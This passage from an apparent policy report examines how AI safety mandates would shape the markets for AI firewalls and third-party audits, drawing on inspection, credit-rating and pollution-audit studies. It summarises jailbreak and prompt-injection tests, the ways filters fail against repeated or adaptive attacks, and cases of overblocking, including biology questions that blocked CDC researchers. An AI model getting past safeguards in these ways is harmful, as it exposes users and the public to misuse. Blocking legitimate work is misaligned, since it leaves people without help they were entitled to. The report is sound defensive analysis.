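The researchers conclude that each market should have only one inspection company. Companies would still compete for the contract at each tender, but drivers could not shop around for a pass. Inspections might be slower under such a monopoly, because they became 26% faster after a competitor arrived, although the inspectors may just have been less careful. The researchers found no clear improvement in other measures of service, such as cleanliness.

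If the same holds for security testing, a government may have to choose between honest testers and a competitive market. Giving one testing company the sole right to test a group of firms could entrench that tester for years. Regular tenders would limit that if losing bidders stayed in business long enough to bid again.

### What a good name is worth

Most garages are small businesses, little known outside their neighbourhoods. A famous tester might behave better because it has a reputation to lose, and credit-rating agencies have long made this argument about themselves. Borrowers pay for their ratings and want high ones, but investors will stop trusting an agency if its highly rated borrowers keep failing to repay.

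Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for decades. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition.

Their grades rose and became less informative where Fitch had a larger share. Agencies divide borrowers into a safer "investment grade" and a riskier "speculative grade". One analysis used only Standard & Poor's ratings, for lack of data. In that analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, compared with 2.2 times where it was high.

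Becker and Milbourn suggest that accurate ratings cost an agency money, which it recovers only through future business. Competition makes that future business less profitable, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Feedback is also slow, because an agency may grade a bond ten or twenty years before the borrower has to repay it, and by then the analyst may have retired. Borrowers were probably not shopping for leniency in this case, since the two older agencies graded almost every corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid.

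Fitch might simply have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from company accounts, and their predictions were no less accurate where Fitch was strong. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question and found that the result depends on how researchers adjust for differences between industries.

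Competition has improved some other kinds of assessment. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of ratings of insurance companies, which became more informative when a second agency entered the market. They also cite evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so people can see their mistakes sooner.

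### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how testers were paid to see what happened, which none of these studies could do. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their licences every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a false report could cost an auditor its licence.

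A factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, but a proper one cost perhaps $800, so some auditors were clearly not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Faulty instruments would not explain this clustering, because they would sometimes have overstated the pollution.

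The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, roughly twice what other factories reported paying.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
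- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some testing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it properly when they had a financial reason to.

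The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings, and the dirtiest factories improved most. The factories had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator regularly punished gross violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

This is the strongest evidence that honest testing can reduce harm as well as improve paperwork, but it doesn't show which part of the system produced these results. The researchers introduced the parts together and think each depended on the others. Without re-checks, a central fund might have let auditors take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, since too many readings still fell just under the limit. Any government considering pooled fees for AI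 audits should therefore budget for re-checks as well.

### Testers with few clients

Unlike garages and Gujarati auditors, the organisations that test the largest AI models have few possible clients, often depend on them for access as well as money, and are well known.

An evaluation vendor with few clients has less financial reason to be honest, because it has less business to lose if it is caught. Suppose a vendor has five developers as clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. If failing a model brings a 50% chance of losing that client, honesty costs the vendor $1 million on average. If the vendor passes the model and somebody exposes the bad work, it loses all its business, worth $10 million. Passing the model is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. For a vendor with fifty such clients, the threshold is 1%, because exposure would cost it $100 million.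 These numbers are invented, and exposure might not ruin a real vendor. The big rating agencies are still in business after giving top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

A public name therefore helps only if bad work comes to light soon enough and hurts the tester enough when it does. Bad work on some AI tests probably would come to light, because outsiders can attack a model themselves once the developer releases it. If simple attacks work in the first week on a model that a tester declared resistant to them, everyone will know. An AI firewall in a bank is harder to check because the public can't inspect it and the bank doesn't want to publicize its failures. An opinion about a developer's internal safety practices is even harder to check because outsiders can't see the records or talk to the staff. And if the opinion concerns a rare catastrophe,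 a careless evaluator may be right for years by luck, like a rating agency whose borrowers have not yet had to repay.

The Gujarat re-checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks and expect a similar number. A second team can likewise repeat a fixed set of attacks on an unchanged AI model. A judgement that a developer's precautions are adequate is harder to re-check, because two honest experts may disagree. Re-checking also can't make up for a lack of skill. The payment-card scanners would have missed the flaws in the login pages no matter who paid, and a second scan by the same methods would probably have missed them too.

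## What would a mandate do to the market for AI firewalls?

Even a loosely worded mandate would probably sell a lot of AI firewalls, because they are easy to buy and to show to an inspector. Whether the bank's customers would be any safer depends on how well the filters work and on what the mandate asks for.

### How a filter decides

The firewall sits between the bank's assistant and whatever the assistant reads or writes. Its main part is usually a classifier, a small AI model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. The classifier scores each request by how closely it resembles an attack, and the firewall blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. A second classifier can score the reply while the assistant is still writing it.

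A reply can look harmless alone but harmful next to the question, so the AI developer Anthropic replaced its two filters with one that reads both together (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic later added a very cheap first check that passes only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a full classifier. This check reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text. A firewall vendor can't copy that for a bank that rents its model, because neither the vendor nor the bank has access to those calculations.

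Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day. These invented figures show what one filter might do at three settings:

| Block scores above | Attacks missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 50 |

Anthropic set a limit on false alarms for the first version of its filters, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by almost 24%.

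The bank could also assume that some attacks will get through, and limit what the assistant can do when they do. For example, it could require an employee's approval for any refund over $50, or cut off the assistant's access to customer accounts while it reads a document from an outsider. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. He wants designers to concentrate on limits that ordinary software enforces. The refund limit holds however cleverly an attacker words the document. But the limit also makes the assistant less useful, which may be why a filter is easier to sell.

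### What a 99% score means

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a filter that stops 99% of attacks, even though the bank might reasonably think a filter advertised that way solves its problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

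Real injection attempts are not independent, as test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reported the results from the model's system card, the developer's published account of its testing. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Some test cases apparently resisted every attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, so the safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked by then. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards. Attack success rates against the same model therefore ranged from zero to nearly 80%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

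The simple calculation can also overstate how well the filter works, because attackers learn from their failures. Research suggests that attackers who adapt to a particular filter do better than those who reuse old attacks.

False alarms are a bigger daily nuisance. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of a million harmless daily requests stops 10,000 of them. If it also catches 99 of the bank's 100 attacks, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is a real attack, and an employee who reviews them will soon stop expecting to find one. The bank also has a strong reason to raise the threshold when it is annoying 10,000 customers a day. At the loosest setting in the table, the complaints almost disappear, but the filter misses 40 attacks a day.

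Anthropic has faced the same pressure. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%. False alarms in biology can be serious. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked Centers for Disease Control researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.

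Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate dangerous from harmless biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, rather than simply loosening the filter. These changes can reduce false alarms without letting through many more attacks. A bank that buys its filter from a vendor may be able to change only the threshold.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Most of the good evidence concerns the biggest developers' own safeguards, which combine filters with training the model to refuse. Testers mainly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests.

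The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to get past the biological safeguards rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) puts the increase at from about ten minutes to seven hours. Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted jailbreaks. He credits the improvement to engineering effort, which developers put where they see the most danger. Getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a bank worried about refund fraud may not get the stronger protection.

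Less specialised attackers have succeeded too. In spring 2026 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. But the auditors got around them with common techniques, and each system produced a workable plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but assembling it by hand might have taken weeks or months.

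Developers themselves report better figures, though these are still far from 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, before any filter or account check is applied.

The best published result for a filter comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts to break the newest version of Anthropic's filter over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. On a month of real traffic, the filter would have refused only 0.05% of requests.

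Attackers found one hole in the new version in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older filters. That is too few for a confident comparison. If the new version were no better, they would have been expected to find about four holes, and would have found one or none by luck about 12% of the time. Paid volunteers are also not the most dangerous attackers. They found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

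Most companies will not buy Anthropic's filter. Many could use free ones, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares two free filters with a new design on jailbreaks collected from real use. The last column shows how many false alarms each filter would raise in a million harmless requests, based on its false-alarm rate.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
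| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.0% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 49.2% | 2.2% | 22,000 |
| GuardrailAgent | 87.5% | 1.6% | 16,000 |

GuardrailAgent's own designers made the comparison, and Meta and OpenAI built their filters to detect harmful content in general rather than jailbreaks specifically. Still, a bank could install either filter, truthfully call it a recognised AI safeguard, and let through about half of jailbreak attacks.

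Results also vary widely depending on the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a free filter from the start-up Protect AI, on a set in which many of the harmless prompts contained attack-like language. With its threshold set to block only 1% of the harmless prompts, the filter caught none of the attacks. At 5%, it caught 0.3%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar weakness in IBM's free Granite filter, which wrongly blocked under 2% of harmless prompts that contained one suspicious word but almost 11% of those that contained three. A filter that works for a business whose prompts rarely mention attacks may therefore be unusable at a security company, whose staff write about them routinely.

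Buyers know even less about the commercial products. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested detectors that anyone can download or get under licence, and found two that caught over 70% of injections on each of two tests with almost no false alarms. It left out the commercial services because they are closed, so a bank choosing a paid filter may have no evidence of how well it works except the vendor's claims.

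### The case for buying one anyway

A filter can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. If it makes an attack take seven hours instead of ten minutes, it will deter many people, especially those who only want a fraudulent $50 refund.

Other safeguards also make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If the bank locks an account after ten blocked attacks, an attacker facing the filter that blocks 99% of attacks has about a 10% chance of getting through before the lock, compared with 99.3% over 500 attempts without a lock. The attacker can open more accounts, but each one takes time and may leave evidence. The NCSC's David C likewise recommends watching for failed attempts, since attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack. These measures work less well against text hidden in documents, which can arrive from many innocent customers.

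Layers help more if they fail on different attacks. Suppose the filter lets through 1% of attacks and the assistant ignores nine in ten of those. One attack in a thousand then succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts falls to 39%. If both layers are weak against the same attacks, the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that a check on the model's internal calculations made rather different mistakes from a classifier that reads text, and that combining the two worked much better than combining two text classifiers. So a company that already has a text filter would probably gain more from limiting refunds than from buying a second one.

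Good evidence also supports making the check separate from the assistant. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave fifteen models web pages with hidden instructions, asking them first to spot attacks and then, separately, to carry out a task. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed a hidden instruction, the same model had flagged it in the detection test, so a separate check could have caught most of the injections that fooled the assistant. It would also have flagged many harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the fewest false alarms among the leading models, still rejected roughly 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

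The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers were combining safeguards at several stages and that success rates for prompt injection had fallen over the year. Filters also let developers sell models they might otherwise hold back. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone but restricts Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the safeguards make general release possible.

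### The market before any mandate

Large security companies began buying the specialists before any government had required AI firewalls. The prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and the 2025 dates come from a timeline by Security Careers Help.

| Start-up | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
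| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |

These six deals total about $2.1 billion, and the buying has continued. Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy two more companies, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

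The acquirers had a simple motive, since they already had customers to whom they could sell the filters. Some may also have paid more because they expected regulation. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*, an investor research report, points out that Check Point sells to more than 100,000 organisations and can add Lakera's filter when a contract comes up for renewal. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in an even better position because they offer filters alongside the services through which businesses rent AI models, so a customer can switch one on without dealing with another supplier.

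The market may still be open to new firms. Six different companies bought the six start-ups, and those buyers presumably compete with one another. The chance of a $300 million sale is also a good reason to found another start-up. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes one that appeared in September 2026, well after most of the takeovers.

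A mandate would add thousands of customers who mainly want to satisfy a regulator, and a filter included in a contract they already have would be ideal for them. An independent start-up would win few of these customers unless the mandate made them consider the quality of the filter.

Free filters limit what vendors can charge, unless the mandate requires certification, because someone would then have to pay to certify a product that earns no money. One certificate might cover every user, as with OpenSSL's encryption module. Meta or Google could easily afford that, but a volunteer project might drop out of the market.

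### Three ways to write the rule

The least demanding rule would only require installing a filter. The bank could comply by switching on whatever its cloud provider includes and setting the threshold so high that it rarely blocks anything. All three settings in the invented table would satisfy an inspector, as would a filter that catches half of all jailbreaks. Under the payment-card rules, companies installed web application firewalls and then left them alone. AI filters need at least as much attention as those firewalls. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warns that AI safeguards require continuous development and significant resources.

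This wording would also suit established suppliers best, since it rewards convenience and they are the most convenient. The bank would get no credit for refund limits. David C warns security teams that no "product or appliance" can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and tells them to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" it. A rule requiring companies to buy such a product would fit poorly with that advice.

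A mandate that requires filters to pass a fixed test is better. A regulator might require a filter to catch 90% of 1,000 known attacks while blocking no more than 1% of harmless requests. It would need both numbers because a filter could catch every attack by blocking everything. Some filters would fail, and buyers would finally be able to compare paid products with free ones. The test would cost little to run, so a small vendor could take it as easily as Cisco.

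If a mandate set a test, vendors would train on it. Even without cheating, a filter tuned to 1,000 known attacks will do worse on new ones, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* treats its own detection rates as upper limits for that reason. The format of the test material would also partly determine which vendors did best. *BrowseSafe++* found that converting the same web pages to a simpler text format cut the share of attacks detected by about 14 to 16 percentage points, even though the full text of every attack remained.

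In June 2026, the American government responded to a single known attack on an AI model. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter would block new techniques. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software flaws anyway, so the extra false alarms may have brought little security benefit.

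The third wording, "withstand persistent attack", comes closest to what the bank needs. Skilled people would attack the product for a set time and adapt as they went. The time limit is essential because AISI got past every system it tested. A rule that allowed no successful attack ever would either ban every product or go unenforced.

The rule would also have to define a successful attack, or a trivial bypass would count the same as one that empties an account. Anthropic has published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Scores depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Those criteria seem sensible for a powerful model, but a bank would care more about how much money was stolen. Regulators should also consider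 that these companies would be helping to write a scale for grading their own products.

Persistent testing is expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the 1,736 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's filter would cost about $350,000. A vendor with 1,000 customers could afford that, but it might put one with 20 out of business. Results also depend on the attackers' skill and how much access they get. OpenAI describes giving AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, and letting it switch off parts of the system during testing. If a vendor gave testers only a login page, they would find fewer weaknesses and its product would look safer than it was.

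The cost of testing would favour large vendors less if the rule applied to the bank's whole assistant instead of the firewall alone. Forty hours of attack would cost $8,000 at the same rate, and the bank would pay it whichever vendor it chose. The testers would try to move money or read another customer's balance, and fooling the filter would count only if it led to one of those. The refund limit would then help the bank pass. With tight enough limits, the bank might pass with a free filter or none at all.

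## What would a mandate do to the market for AI evaluations and audits?

A rule requiring banks to hire people to attack their AI assistants would create work for testers. Illinois is the only state that requires the largest AI developers to pay for yearly outside audits, and its requirement will create work for auditors instead. A firm that is very good at attacking models may be unable to check a company's records against its promises, so the wording of a mandate largely determines which firms get the work.

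### What an Illinois auditor would check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework must cover ten subjects, from catastrophic risks to the security of model weights, and the developer must follow it.

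But the developer decides what to promise. The act sets no minimum amount of testing and no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose one developer promises 500 hours of expert attacks before each release and does 400. Another promises "appropriate testing" and does 20 hours. The auditor would probably have to report the first developer's shortfall, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty. The second developer could get a clean report after doing a twentieth of the testing.

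Publication makes vague promises a little less attractive, because critics can compare the two frameworks. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the second developer could not safely advertise its 20 hours as thorough. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. A good auditor would report it if the head of safety had no way to delay a release.

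The act doesn't guarantee work for outside testers, because it doesn't require developers to hire them. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and before each release the developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that hardly used any could presumably comply by saying so, though some may hire testers to avoid that embarrassment.

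### Who reads the report

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may first remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

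State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. Yet the act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted report that the attorney general or the state's emergency agency holds, so legislators apparently expected officials to have one sometimes. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, since developers must keep the full version for as long as they offer the model and for five years afterward. Otherwise, only the developer and the auditor it paid are certain to read the full report.

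An auditor can't easily build a reputation for thoroughness on reports that outsiders can't read. If one auditor found three times as many faults as another, and the developers blacked out most of them, the developers who hire auditors could tell which one was better, but the public could not.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a report on how someone could steal model weights would help thieves. But that is a stronger reason to keep the details off a website than to withhold them from a few officials with security training. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also send officials the redacted version, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

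### The rules on independence and skill

The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. This rules out the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. The same arrangement produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Gujarat at least licensed its auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, while Illinois does neither. The act also fines only developers, so a careless auditor risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit under another law, but no penalty under the act.

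An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Nobody checks this in advance. An accounting firm could probably qualify by keeping a few specialists on contract. If those specialists started their own firm, they would have the same expertise but no past audits to show clients.

The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. That framework helps a company organise its own work, but it doesn't specify how many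 test records an auditor has to read, or how serious a fault has to be before the report must mention it.

Without common standards, two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer, so a developer could look for the auditor whose method suits it better.

### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires anyone to buy an audit. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 anyone must register before offering, selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an applicant supplies its contact details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, with the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Applicants don't have to pass an examination.

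The law does have useful rules for the audits themselves. A registered auditor may not review its own work, or assign someone who was responsible for the relevant systems at the client during the past year. In its report, the auditor must describe what it did not assess and where it lacked access or evidence. This disclosure would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as complete, but the report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

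Licensed accountants get easier terms. They have to register too, but if they follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its independence rules, and it treats their reports as adequate if the reports also address the required subjects. If someone complains and the state agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The exemption appears to cover any extra professional standards the agency adopts later. If California decided in 2030 that AI auditors need more technical training, a specialist firm would have to comply, while an accounting firm could apparently rely on its profession's general duty of competence.

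There is a decent argument for this, since accountants already answer to a regulator that can take away their licences, and two sets of rules would be wasteful. Still, it gives established firms a legal advantage that has nothing to do with how well they understand AI.

Registration fees could have a similar effect. The law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a global accounting firm but perhaps an employee's salary at a start-up. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay $5,000. These figures illustrate a risk rather than predict the fees, because the final scheme may cost less and the state doesn't have to recover the full cost from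 fees.

At least one small vendor, the AI auditing firm BABL AI, wanted the law anyway. Its chief executive testified about the bill's potential to strengthen trust in AI audits. A specialist may well gain more from a registry that makes its trade look respectable than it loses in fees, and a careful firm has good reason to want rules that its sloppier competitors must follow. But BABL AI is already in the market, and such firms are rarely the best judges of how hard it should be to enter.

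### Voluntary verifiers

The other California law, SB 813, deals with IVOs, the private bodies that the FRONTIER Act would license federally. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final law lets IVOs charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

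As first drafted, SB 813 would have let a developer use a model's certification by an approved private body as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

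The original defence would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates from whichever body granted them most readily. Dropping it removed most of that danger but also most of the demand for certificates, so an IVO in California now has to persuade customers that its opinion is worth paying for.

Legislators also dropped a planned state commission. According to the California Assembly, it would have written minimum standards for compliance with the law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the commission's removal but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. It's hard to write criteria for competent assessors if nobody can yet say what a competent assessment looks like, but by dropping the commission, legislators gave up the state's best means of finding out.

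The agency will now convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it may consult existing auditors and IVOs. These people know the subject, but IVOs would assess the AI companies, and the auditors and IVOs would benefit if the criteria matched their own methods. The law also lets the agency consult start-ups, but this will help only if they have staff free to attend.

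A late change to SB 813's definition of an audit shows how easily a rule can shift from checking results to checking paperwork. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that the company needs to comply with state law, which suits accountants much better. IVOs must still have expertise in assessing risk, so the law keeps some role for people who understand models, but no company has to hire an IVO.

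### Virginia and the federal plan

Virginia has only ordered a study. The legislature passed two bills with identical reporting duties, HB 797 and SB 384, so sources cite either one as the law. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed a joint commission on technology to consider whether an IVO framework is feasible, what measurable signs of risk exist, and what the scheme would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider licensing. The deadline was 1 November 2026. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reports that the House sponsor, Cliff Hayes, expects the state to regulate AI in 2027, and the Transparency Coalition thinks Virginia could become a good place for IVO start-ups.

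Fathom, which advocates IVOs, helped to promote the idea in both states. Fathom (2026) applauded the Virginia law, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. The similar bills are therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than they look, though that doesn't make the idea a bad one.

Congress has considered the most demanding version. In June's draft Great American AI Act, the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have licensed IVOs to check both whether a developer was complying and whether its precautions were adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs and has IVOs assess only the precautions. A new Commerce Department official would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those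 requirements would make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising very little.

| Law or bill | Who must hire an assessor | How the assessor qualifies | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | No state approval | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registration, compulsory from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law |
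| California SB 813 | Nobody | State designation, criteria due by 2028 | Risks of a model or system |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO provisions (bill) | Very large developers | Federal licence | Whether precautions are adequate |

Under the federal bill, an IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. An IVO with two clients might therefore have to choose between keeping quiet and making a report that could get a model suspended at the company that provides half its income. The duty to report would give an honest IVO some protection, because it could tell the client that it had no choice. A timid one, however, could decide that the risk was serious but not quite imminent, and outsiders would find that judgement very hard to challenge.

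### Who could do the work?

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is roughly right, because few organisations can do the whole job, though plenty of people can do part of it.

Accounting firms know how to sample records, question managers and sign an opinion that others will rely on. Most of an Illinois audit is this kind of work. If a framework requires the safety committee to approve each release, an accountant can check the minutes but probably can't tell whether the committee relied on a worthless test. Large accounting firms also use AI and advise clients on it, so a developer they audit might also be their supplier or business partner. The Illinois ban on financial interests may cover some of these relationships, but the act doesn't define "financial interest".

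Security assessors, including the firms that certify defence contractors, could check how a developer guards its model weights. That is one important subject out of ten, and the same firms may never have tested whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Specialist non-profits such as METR, which evaluates what frontier models can do, understand the models best. These organisations are often small and may not want to spend time checking whether a company updated its framework within the last year. A research group that signs a formal audit opinion also takes on legal risks that it avoids when it publishes a paper.

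New firms could hire from all of these groups, but a developer choosing its first auditor under a new law will probably want one that officials have heard of.

The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to sign the report and specialists to examine the models. Illinois allows auditors to contract with experts, and the FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. This could work well if the specialists have enough influence over the conclusion. But the accounting firm would hold the contract with the developer and could replace specialists who kept finding expensive problems.

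The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) starts with the profession, proposing a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. This is slower than requiring an audit by a fixed date, and developers can refuse audits in the meantime. But it makes it less likely that the first firms to win contracts will define competence by their existing practices.

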